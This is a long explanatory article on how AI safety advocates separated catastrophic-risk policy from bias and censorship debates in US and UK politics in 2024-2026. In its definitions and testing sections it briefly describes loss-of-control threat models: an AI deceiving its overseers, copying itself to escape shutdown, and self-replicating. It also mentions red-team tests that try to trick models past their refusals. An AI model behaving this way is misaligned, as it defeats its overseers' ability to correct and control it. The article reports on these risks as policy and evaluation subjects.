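# How AI safety advocates separated catastrophic-risk policy from censorship in the 2025 political climate

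## What are the two agendas that safety advocates tried to separate?

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) covers two broad concerns. The first is catastrophe, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The second is fairness and information, which includes AI that discriminates, spreads falsehoods or produces offensive material. Between 2022 and 2024 the American and British governments dealt with both in the same documents, often under the word "safety". That became awkward for AI safety advocates, who campaign to prevent catastrophe, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2024, because some prominent Republicans saw work on bias and misinformation as a cover for censorship. Many of these advocates set out to persuade the right that preventing disasters has nothing to do with policing speech.

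### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable damage. One possible cause is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm. For example, someone with no laboratory training might get step-by-step help from a chatbot in growing a dangerous pathogen. Another is loss of control, where an AI system acts against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Such a system might deceive the engineers who oversee it and copy itself onto other computers before they can shut it down. The UK government chose misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus for the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

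AI ethics covers research and policy on present harms such as discrimination, unfairness and misinformation. In one notorious case, the Dutch tax authority used software that scored childcare benefit claims by their likelihood of error or fraud and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor.

Content moderation means platforms or AI developers deciding which speech or outputs to remove, limit or refuse. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began removing posts claiming that the Covid-19 virus was man-made, a policy it dropped that May. When critics in this debate allege censorship, they mostly mean that government officials press companies into suppressing lawful speech or opinions.

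These definitions are hard to apply in practice. A developer can use the same methods to train a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and to refuse to write an ethnic joke. Disinformation is also hard to classify. A false rumour about a vaccine belongs with AI ethics, but a hostile state's campaign of a million fake posts looks much like misuse. Anyone who wants to separate the agendas has to do so by the kind of harm at stake, because the techniques overlap.

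### How governments joined the agendas

Much of the American policy built on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In January 2023 it published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Congress had ordered the framework in a 2020 act, before Joe Biden took office.

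NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's third chapter, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe", "fair with harmful bias managed", security, privacy and transparency. NIST kept safety separate from fairness, defining it narrowly as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, and told organisations to give the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death. But it also asked them to weigh all seven characteristics together and described "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable, so a company following the guidance had to consider fairness as well as safety.

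Biden tied the agendas together more visibly in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In one sentence of the opening section, he warned of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. The order then lists eight principles. In the paragraph on safety and security, Biden called for testing for dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and promised labels for AI-generated content. A later principle commits the government to "advancing equity and civil rights" and cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document.

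The duties that the order placed on developers were more selective. They fell on companies building what Biden called dual-use foundation models: large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples of such a risk:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
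- evading human control through deception.

Companies had to tell the government about the training of such models, their protection from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Until officials set a better threshold, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report their test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

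Bias is missing from that interim list, but it came in through the definition of red-teaming, which Biden's officials had described as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", alongside unforeseen behaviour and misuse. The order's chapter on safety and security has the same mixture. Its measures against biological weapons, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, come directly before a section on synthetic content, in which Biden asked for ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated material. The only outputs he sought to prevent in that section were child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. A critic could therefore correctly point to bias and disinformation on the order's first page, and a defender could correctly answer that its reporting duties dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and control.

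Britain followed three days later, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the close of the Bletchley summit. It was the first government body of its kind. According to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its staff would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The government had emphasized misuse and loss of control when planning the summit, but it also included social harms in the institute's brief.

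The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for the institute's testing. One was dual-use capabilities, including cybercrime, biology and chemistry, as well as persuasion and large-scale disinformation. Another was societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. The institute would also test how well developers' safeguards held up and look for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or replicating without help. It had no power over speech or anything else, and ministers stated that it was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

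The corresponding US body was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Commerce Department set up within NIST after Biden's order. It gained its main practical tool in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presents the agreements as advancing the aims of the Biden order. Pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities before release, is one of the main things safety advocates want from government.

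A month earlier, the same agency, NIST, had finished *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion to its existing framework. The companion covers systems that generate text and images, and it lists twelve risks without ranking them, including information that could help build weapons of mass destruction, harmful bias, "information integrity" (NIST's term for the problem of misinformation) and cyberattack. Catastrophic risk gained little from being listed with the others. NIST left out speculative dangers from more advanced future systems, which removed most of what advocates mean by loss of control, and it cited research in which chatbots gave would-be biological attackers little help beyond what a search engine provides.

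### Who the advocates are

Five American groups carried much of the argument about catastrophic risk to Washington, and they did not all want the same thing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has the broadest programme. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded it in late 2023 to work on current harms, national security and emerging risks together. It takes no corporate or foreign money, and its named donors include Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant to the group of $3 million over two years as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

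The AI Policy Network separates the two agendas much more sharply. It lobbies Congress about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and about loss of control over AI. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, contrasted this focus with that of groups concerned with "current harms". At the time of this 2025 appeal, the network had received $629,000 for lobbying, all from individuals, and needed $1.17 million for the year. It had held more than two dozen private events with members of Congress, and its contacts were split about evenly between the parties. Starr listed rapid partisan polarization among the things that could make the effort fail.

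The Center for AI Policy made the most ambitious requests of lawmakers and was unusually frank with them about human extinction. Its model law would have created a federal oversight body, independent checks on AI systems and security requirements for hardware. The group started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. It closed in mid-2025 for lack of funds, as its *AI Policy Weekly #77* reported.

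The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022, is mainly a research organisation. It became widely known in May 2023 for a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of professors and several heads of AI companies. Its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wants to reduce "global-scale risks", but its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* also include more federal money for American chip factories, in case China invades Taiwan and cuts off the supply of chips.

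The Alliance for Secure AI is the newest of these groups and has the clearest roots on the right. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and later ran campaigns for Republicans including Senator John Cornyn. Since 2025 the Alliance has worked to educate the public about the risks of advanced AI. It supports limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

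### Timeline

- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump won the US presidential election.
- Late 2024: Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to take "safety" out of the US institute's name, as Chris MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, recalled.
- December 2024: Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report that treated federal AI policy as a threat to free speech.
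- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's AI order, a change that CounselStack records in its edition of the US Code.
- 23 January 2025: Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order (Federal Register (2025) has the text).
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.
- 14 February 2025: Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, the subject of The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.
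- Later in February 2025: Axios reported that the Trump administration planned to dismiss probationary employees at the US AISI, who made up most of its staff.
- 22 May 2025: The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.
- June 2025: The US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* covered.
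- 1 July 2025: The Senate struck the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill.
- 23 July 2025: Trump published an AI Action Plan and signed an order against "woke AI", a hostile label for AI that supposedly favours progressive views over accuracy.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House proposed a light-touch framework for AI, and conservative groups formed a coalition for stricter rules, as reported in Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).
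- June 2026: House members unveiled a draft AI bill that would override state laws.
- November 2026: The Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits sued leading AI companies in a California court to freeze the development of new models.

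## Why did some Republicans regard AI safety as censorship?

Republicans who called AI safety censorship were extending an older complaint about social media. They believed that Biden's officials had pushed Facebook and other platforms into removing lawful posts, especially about Covid-19, and they expected officials to treat chatbots the same way. The fullest version of the argument is *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report that Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published on 18 December 2024. By then the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan of Ohio, had spent almost two years investigating how officials dealt with technology companies, partly through a subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government.

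### The argument of the House report

The staff's case runs in five steps:

1. Biden's officials pressed social media companies to remove lawful speech.
2. Words such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias" are so vague that officials can apply them to opinions they dislike.
3. AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House in those same words.
4. Developers then let government testers examine new models before release.
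5. Officials therefore have a lever over what models say, and can pull it before the public sees the model.

If a developer trains a chatbot never to voice some opinion, nobody outside the company may notice, whereas the author of a deleted Facebook post can complain. For anyone who accepts the first four steps of the argument, this makes its conclusion more alarming than anything that happened on social media.

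The staff cited the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AISI in August 2024 as evidence of early access. NIST had tied the tests to Biden's order and to the companies' voluntary commitments, both of which mention bias. The US institute also planned to collaborate closely with the UK AISI in giving the two companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". The staff quoted the words about bias and misinformation from the UK government's announcement of the British institute's launch, but left out the rest of the sentence, which was about losing control of AI. They could also have cited a later passage, where ministers said the institute might provide tools to, for example, analyse training data for bias.

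The weaponization subcommittee had already accused the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, in February 2024 of paying universities and nonprofits to build AI tools for censoring online speech. That complaint was about government using AI to police people's speech, while the December report was about government controlling what AI systems say. The Wyoming Republican Harriet Hageman (2026) combined the two complaints in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. She quoted the staff's claim that AI companies "raced to comply with the government's directives" and even let officials inspect models before release. Yet the bill she was promoting, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, deals with the February complaint. As she describes it, the bill would let people sue officials who use AI to violate their speech rights. Her description doesn't mention pre-deployment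 testing.

### How well the steps hold up

There is good evidence that Biden administration officials pressed social media companies. *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), by Jordan's staff on the House Judiciary Committee, concluded that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in direct response to the administration's criticism. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that senior officials had repeatedly pressured the company for months over Covid-19 posts, including jokes, but that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. Whether the pressure was illegal coercion is unsettled. Two states and several social media users sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that they had no standing to bring the case, and did not decide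 whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

The complaint about vague words is fair too, at least for chatbots. Deciding whether an answer about immigration or policing shows "harmful bias" usually requires some view of immigration or policing, so officials' own views can affect the decision. Some analysts who took catastrophic risk seriously, such as Dean Ball, who later worked in Trump's White House, agreed with part of the charge. The staff's own example was Google's Gemini image generator, which drew some of America's founders as Black, Asian and Native American men. AP's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) traces that mistake to Google's attempt to correct a skew its own researchers had measured. The episode is good evidence that work on bias can distort what a model produces, but poor evidence that officials made anyone do that work.

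In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, as well as testing for biological and cyber dangers before release. The staff's phrase about racing to comply with "directives" overstates this, since the companies could have declined. The reporting duties in Biden's order were binding, but none of them restricted what a developer's model could say.

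Nobody disputes that the government got early access, so the more useful evidence is what testers did with it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published the same day as the House report, describes tests by the American and British institutes in three areas: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The American testers gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. In the British tests, o1 solved 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. In biology, the Americans asked multiple-choice questions about practical research and found o1 about level with its rivals. They also had it try to improve other machine-learning models, a rough measure of whether AI can speed up its own development. The published results contain nothing on political opinions, bias or misinformation.

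An earlier joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came a little closer to examining what a model will say. The institutes added a fourth area, which NIST called "safeguard efficacy". Testers who study safeguards try to trick a model into giving answers that its developer has trained it to refuse. A government that can test refusals about nerve agents could use the same staff and methods to test refusals about elections. There is no sign that the US AISI was moving toward such tests. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse, with one appendix applying the advice to chemical and biological weapons and another applying it to cyberattacks.

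The staff inferred that the institutes had a way to pressure developers, and they had some basis for this. The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before o1 went on sale, which gave officials a private channel to the developer when changes are easiest to make. Neither institute could block a release, but the White House had no legal power to delete Facebook posts either, and the committee's point about social media was that pressure can work without such power. To support their argument, the staff would need a case in which officials used early access to change what a model says about a lawful subject. Three months after the report came out, Jordan was still asking companies for documents that might contain evidence of one.

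### Does weapons testing belong in the argument?

Testing AI models for catastrophic risks is not in itself censorship. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures an ability, and the result doesn't depend on the tester's views on vaccines or gender. A developer that responds by making its model refuse to help hackers has not suppressed an opinion. A strict defender of free speech might still object if a model refuses to discuss biology that is lawful to publish, but that was not the committee's complaint.

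A better reason for including the o1 test is its link to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA protects American computer networks, and it also used to pass reports of election falsehoods to social media companies. Republicans came to regard it as a centre of government censorship. A Senate Commerce Committee paper urged members of Congress to remember CISA when they considered new AI agencies, because Congress had created it "with widespread bipartisan support to protect national security" and it had then, in the paper's account, turned to policing speech. The House staff could have connected the o1 test to CISA because experts from CISA and the National Security Agency helped with the hacking part.

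This version of the argument is harder for safety advocates to answer. They can show that an institute tests only for weapons and hacking today, but CISA's critics would reply that CISA also started with a narrow security mission. One remedy is to write limits into the law that creates the agency. The Senate Commerce Committee had tried something similar five months before the House report.

### Senator Cruz's amendment

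On 31 July 2024 the committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the US AISI a basis in law. The institute existed because of Biden's order, and the Republican platform adopted that month promised to repeal the order, partly because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". MeriTalk reported that the bill still had Republican sponsors, including Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft supported it.

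Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the committee, proposed a series of amendments. According to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at AI Executive Order*, his amendments to repeal Biden's order and to prevent environmental assessments of AI failed, but one against federal equity requirements passed on a voice vote. It told the president to have a directive issued to federal agencies. Under the wording that Transformer published, the directive would have barred agencies from taking any action or issuing any guidance to the effect that AI should be "designed in an equitable way", or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments". A disparate impact assessment checks whether a system's results differ by race or sex, even if nobody intended them to. The directive would also have barred guidance that ranked one race or sex above another or called the country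 fundamentally racist or sexist.

The committee then approved the whole bill, also on a voice vote. As written, the bill made the separation that safety advocates would later ask for, pairing an institute to test AI models with a ban on federal equity rules for AI.

The bargain was less secure than it looked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, complained that the amendment "guts" Biden's order and any future federal action on AI. That is a broad reading, but it shows how much supporters of AI ethics thought they stood to lose. Democrats had not been persuaded either. A committee spokesperson quoted by IT Brew said the chair had accepted the amendment to avoid giving Cruz a platform and delaying the bill, and expected "many opportunities" to fix it later. The committee formally reported the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation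 Act of 2024* (2024), on 18 December 2024, coincidentally the date of the House report. It did not become law before that Congress ended in January, so none of these expectations were tested. Senators tried again with the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

Cruz wrote the amendment, but it did not win him over to the bill. He complained that the bill would establish a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political staff and people from the big technology companies. Like the House staff, he also objected that NIST's guidance on generative AI had treated misinformation, environmental effects and historical biases as extraordinary risks. Removing every reference to bias would not have resolved his other objection. He told the committee that the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical" and that nobody had ever seen such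 damage. In his view, rich AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies were exaggerating the power of their own products and asking government to save them from themselves. He warned that China would be happy to watch Congress handicap American companies.

Cruz supported some rules about content. In the same opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he promoted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bipartisan bill against revenge pornography and sexual deepfakes, as a tailored answer to a real problem. By that standard, an advocate who wanted his support for work on catastrophic risk had to prove that the work would leave opinions alone and that the danger was real.

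### Jordan's letters to AI companies

On 13 March 2025, Jordan wrote to 16 companies, asking whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor lawful speech. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, the two with testing agreements, as well as Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but not Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Some recipients had little to do with public debate. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* pointed to Adobe and the chipmaker Nvidia, neither of which runs a platform for speech.

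The 16 letters of 13 March 2025 appear to have been requests for information rather than subpoenas, which are legal demands, although Engadget and AP both called them subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* lists them as letters "for information", whereas it lists Jordan's February demands to Alphabet, Meta and others as subpoenas.

Jordan requested documents from January 2020 to the day Biden left office about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of anything that went into or came out of an AI model. Taken literally, this covers an official who asked a company to stop its chatbot from praising a politician, as well as one who asked it to stop the chatbot from explaining how to grow anthrax. House staff had included weapons testing in their argument about speech. The request meant that the companies' lawyers now had to treat records about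 both as potential evidence, which gave employees a reason to be careful about any contact with government testers.

In November 2025 Jordan turned to foreign regulation and subpoenaed OpenAI about its dealings with other governments. He feared that rules in the European Union, Britain and Brazil would restrict what Americans could say and read, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). By the time of the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), ten companies, including xAI, were under subpoena for their communications with foreign officials. Testing for dangerous abilities, meanwhile, continued under Trump. OpenAI has described more than a year of work with CAISI on its models' cyber and chemical-biological capabilities, so the new administration evidently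 did not regard this testing as censorship.

### Musk's definition of safety

While Cruz and Jordan attacked official safety policy, Musk tried to claim the word "safety" for himself. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, published in 2024, describes how the word's meaning had already broadened. Researchers began to speak of "AI safety" about ten years earlier, when they feared that an advanced system might develop aims hostile to humanity. Ethics specialists then drew attention to biased algorithms in lending, hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added "guardrails" to stop chatbots from repeating the lies and hate speech they had learned from the internet. By then the word covered instructions for making bioweapons, mislabeled toxic mushrooms and pictures in which every doctor is white.

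Musk wanted safety to mean removing the guardrails that keep AI from giving offence. He told an audience at the Milken Institute, a think tank, that AI "should not be taught to lie" and should not say untrue things even when the truth is politically incorrect. To explain the danger, he has often cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after its makers order it to hide the purpose of the mission. On this view, training a model to distort the truth for political reasons teaches it to deceive people, and researchers on loss of control fear a deceptive system most.

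He still worried about catastrophe. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in August 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against mass harm. He both feared disaster and resented content moderation, the combination that safety advocates hoped to find on the right.

A campaign against guardrails needs to specify which ones should go, because developers train models to refuse offensive and dangerous requests in much the same way. A rule that AI must tell the truth raises the same problem Republicans saw in "misinformation", since somebody has to decide what is true. Axios called it hopelessly naive to expect AI to settle that in a country so divided over basic facts, and noted that Musk had restricted users of his own platform, X, when they criticised him.

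### The case that bias testing is not censorship

People who work on bias answered that they were looking for errors, many of which had nothing to do with opinion. AP gave examples in its account of the backlash. One study found that the technology in self-driving cars has trouble detecting pedestrians with darker skin, which puts them at greater risk of being run over. Police in several American cities arrested Black men after false matches by face recognition software. In 2019, during Trump's first term, government scientists found that such software performed unevenly by race, sex and age. Testing for these faults restricts nobody's speech, but Cruz's amendment would have stopped agencies from recommending similar tests to developers.

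Companies also had their own reasons to fix these faults. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, devised a scale of skin tones that Google adopted to improve its image tools, replacing a standard that doctors had designed for white patients. Monk told AP that Google wants its products to work for everybody, including people in India, China and Africa. He called that part of the work "kind of DEI-immune", meaning safe from the campaign against diversity programmes. If he is right, the House staff cannot assume that a company that worked on bias was giving in to officials.

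Some of the resistance came from defenders of civil liberties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against online censorship, argued in *President Trump's War On "Woke AI" Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare* that people have a right not to face biased government decisions influenced by machine learning. It opposes using such systems to predict crime or decide punishments. In those cases, the state threatens liberty by using a faulty system, and testing the system for bias is a check on government power.

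These arguments work well for software that sorts people or recognises faces, where testers can count the mistakes, but less well for chatbots and image generators. One study cited by AP found that popular image generators drew a surgeon as a white man about 98% of the time, far above the real share. That is a measurable error when compared with the current profession. But a developer still has to choose whether to match the profession, show more variety or leave the model alone, and critics can reasonably call that choice political.

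Trump's officials did not always make this distinction. In April 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Biden of "promoting social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity" through AI policy. When AP asked for examples, the administration cited a research strategy's warning that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities". This is a factual claim about software, and the studies of face recognition support it.

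Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden and helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the two sides were describing the same problem. She told AP that anyone who says an AI system is ideologically biased has accepted that algorithms can be biased and that this matters, as researchers on discrimination had argued for years. In principle, both sides therefore had a reason to want more testing. But Nelson thought it "quite unlikely" that they would work together, because they had given the problem different names and would keep treating it as two problems.

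## How did safety advocates make their case to the right?

People who wanted Republican support for work on catastrophic risk tried three approaches. One was to limit government safety work to a few severe dangers and drop the rest of the Biden agenda. Most of the Washington groups talked about terrorists, hackers and China, and said little about bias or misinformation. A few people sided with conservatives in the culture war and presented advanced AI as a threat to faith, family and work.

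### A narrow remit

Dean Ball set out the first approach soon after the 2024 election, in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and had gone into AI policy because he feared government would take too much control of the technology. In 2025 he became an AI adviser in Trump's White House and helped write the AI Action Plan. His essay is therefore a good guide to terms that someone in that administration could accept.

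Ball blamed the Biden administration for using every policy to pursue all of its goals at once, a habit he called "everything is everything" liberalism. He complained that officials could not simply bring chip factories to America, because they also had to fight climate change and systemic racism and create union jobs. His main example in AI policy was NIST's risk framework. He quoted one passage that sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and another that advises developers to consult environmental groups, among many others, about balancing equity, the planet and the economy. Ball could accept this as voluntary guidance, but he objected that state legislators had started to build laws on it, in some cases as the minimum standard for companies. He also thought it had turned many Republicans against AI safety, to the point that some wanted to disband the US AISI.

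Ball suggested that Republicans might do the opposite by hiring good technical people, letting them study the major risks and working closely with the leading companies. He had some reason for hope, since voters were worried about AI, Trump had expressed concerns too, and Musk had influence with Trump. Trump's daughter Ivanka had also promoted *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner about the approach of superhuman AI. Ball called this an opportunity but did not predict that Republicans would take it. He wrote that many of them regarded AI safety as another round of "big tech censorship", and that they were "not wholly wrong".

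Ball's offer was narrow in its methods as well as its subject. He considered catastrophic risk mostly theoretical, and thought it justified scientific study but not strict regulation in the near future. Advocates who accepted his terms would get researchers and tests, but no licences or legal duties.

Ball tried the idea out that December on Jon Askonas, a well-connected conservative who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America. They spoke in *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*, an episode of a podcast that Ball had just started with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Askonas guessed that Vance would rank China first among AI threats, censorship second and the economy third, and would put a few more ahead of "AI safety". Ball then asked whether Republicans might support a narrower field, perhaps called "AI security", that dealt only with understanding AI systems and keeping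 them under control.

Askonas liked the technical part. He thought NIST and the National Science Foundation could do useful work there, and that it was important to rescue the research from the "more political versions of AI safety." But he distinguished between making an AI system do what its users tell it and controlling AI as a technology. He found controlling the technology "terrifying" and compared it to central planning and to the rules that, in his view, had destroyed nuclear power. For someone with these views, removing bias from the safety agenda would not make a pause in development any more acceptable. Askonas said that national security was a stronger argument, and that proposals to limit the most powerful models would do better if advocates tied them to the threat of China.

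Zack Davis (2025), a private individual, made one of the clearest statements of the narrow case in a letter to the White House. He wrote that the technical work of building secure AI was separate from "the passing political fads of the moment", and credited the point to Paul Christiano, a researcher at the US AISI. Davis also asked for mandatory reports on the training of the largest models, a requirement of Biden's order that Trump had just abolished.

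### Security and competition

Davis was answering a public consultation. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what should go into Trump's AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March, according to Just Security. More than 8,000 people and organisations replied, according to Mark Brakel in *The White House AI Action Plan*. Respondents already knew what the president wanted, because he had signed an order in January committing the government to "America's AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

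Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) used those three aims as the main headings of its submission. Under national security, it warned that terrorists could use AI to start a pandemic or destroy critical infrastructure. It asked the White House to strengthen the US AISI, which could also examine foreign models such as China's DeepSeek R1. It proposed that companies that build the most advanced models and want government contracts should have to prove that their safeguards stop people from making weapons of mass destruction. It also wanted to keep Biden's last set of limits on chip exports, with small changes.

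The Center for AI Policy's top request was for mandatory national security audits by independent experts. In *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), it was also the bluntest about loss of control, quoting a former OpenAI researcher's remark that extreme failures could look like "a robot rebellion" and warning that millions could die. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, said in *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) that AI would soon direct weapons systems and the energy grid.

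The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, was more flexible. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for early access to new models by agreement with developers, and for tighter controls on chips going to China. It did not insist on keeping the US AISI, which officials could restructure, move or replace with an "AI Center of Excellence" as long as its work continued. The response still covered loss of control, though with little emphasis, by including deception, scheming and automated AI research in its list of abilities to test for.

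These groups said very little about bias or speech. Americans for Responsible Innovation covered scams against old people, sexual deepfakes and data privacy. It named election integrity as something to protect but made no recommendation about it. Radicalization and incitement appear once, in a list of harms that foreigners might cause with rented American computing power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy mentioned persuasion as one of several manipulative behaviours that researchers should learn to measure. The Center for AI Policy's summary of its proposals has nothing on either. The Institute for Progress (2025), an innovation policy think tank that also asked for national security testing, raised censorship as a Chinese problem. It complained that DeepSeek's applications spread propaganda and suppress answers on subjects contentious for the Chinese Communist Party.

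Other respondents addressed the subject, so the silence was a choice. GovTech reported that the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for algorithmic fairness and protection of rights. A scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute warned the administration that trying to combat ideological bias in AI could stifle innovation, and urged it to oppose government-imposed bias instead.

House Republicans feared that officials would use early access to influence the opinions a model expresses. Safety advocates who wanted testing could have used the Cato argument to ask for a written rule limiting testers to the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy instead asked for a focus on security, which is weaker because a later administration can change it.

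The most ambitious version of the security case, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), dealt with speech directly. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and proposed that rival states deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence, keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete by making chips and adopting AI.

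They recommended giving government experts the legal right to test whether a model's safeguards work. They argued that government has to be involved because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. They opposed licensing because good practice changes too quickly for most agencies to keep up. Instead, they proposed that the law presume developers are partly responsible when somebody uses their model to cause great harm.

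A section of the same paper treats both censorship and false information as threats to political stability. The paper argues that misleading content leads societies to bad decisions, while "heavy-handed censorship" destroys trust and provokes a backlash. The three men did not ask for content to be removed. They hoped developers would train AI to make accurate forecasts even when these contradict popular opinion, and that the public would come to trust systems with good track records.

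They also proposed using the legal standard of reasonable care to decide which refusals a chatbot should keep. Under this standard, an AI should avoid the kinds of foreseeable harm that criminal and injury law recognise, but it may offend people and discuss controversial subjects. It could give details about weapons materials to a verified professional and withhold them from a stranger. They saw this as a middle course between the extremes of an AI that obeys only the letter of existing law, which was written for humans, and a "Sanctimonious AI" that refuses anything that might harm or offend somebody.

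This standard addresses a problem that Musk's campaign against guardrails left open, because it distinguishes a nerve agent from an ethnic joke by the harm involved. It also gives a biologist doing lawful work a way to get an answer. Courts would still dispute some cases, as they often do with foreseeable harm, but they would at least be arguing about injury rather than opinions.

### Faith, family and work

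The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, took a different approach in the consultation. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control and compulsory off-switches on all advanced systems, which are among the strictest demands any safety group makes. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the document, had spent 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. He presented the measures as ways to "protect the presidency" from losing power to a machine.

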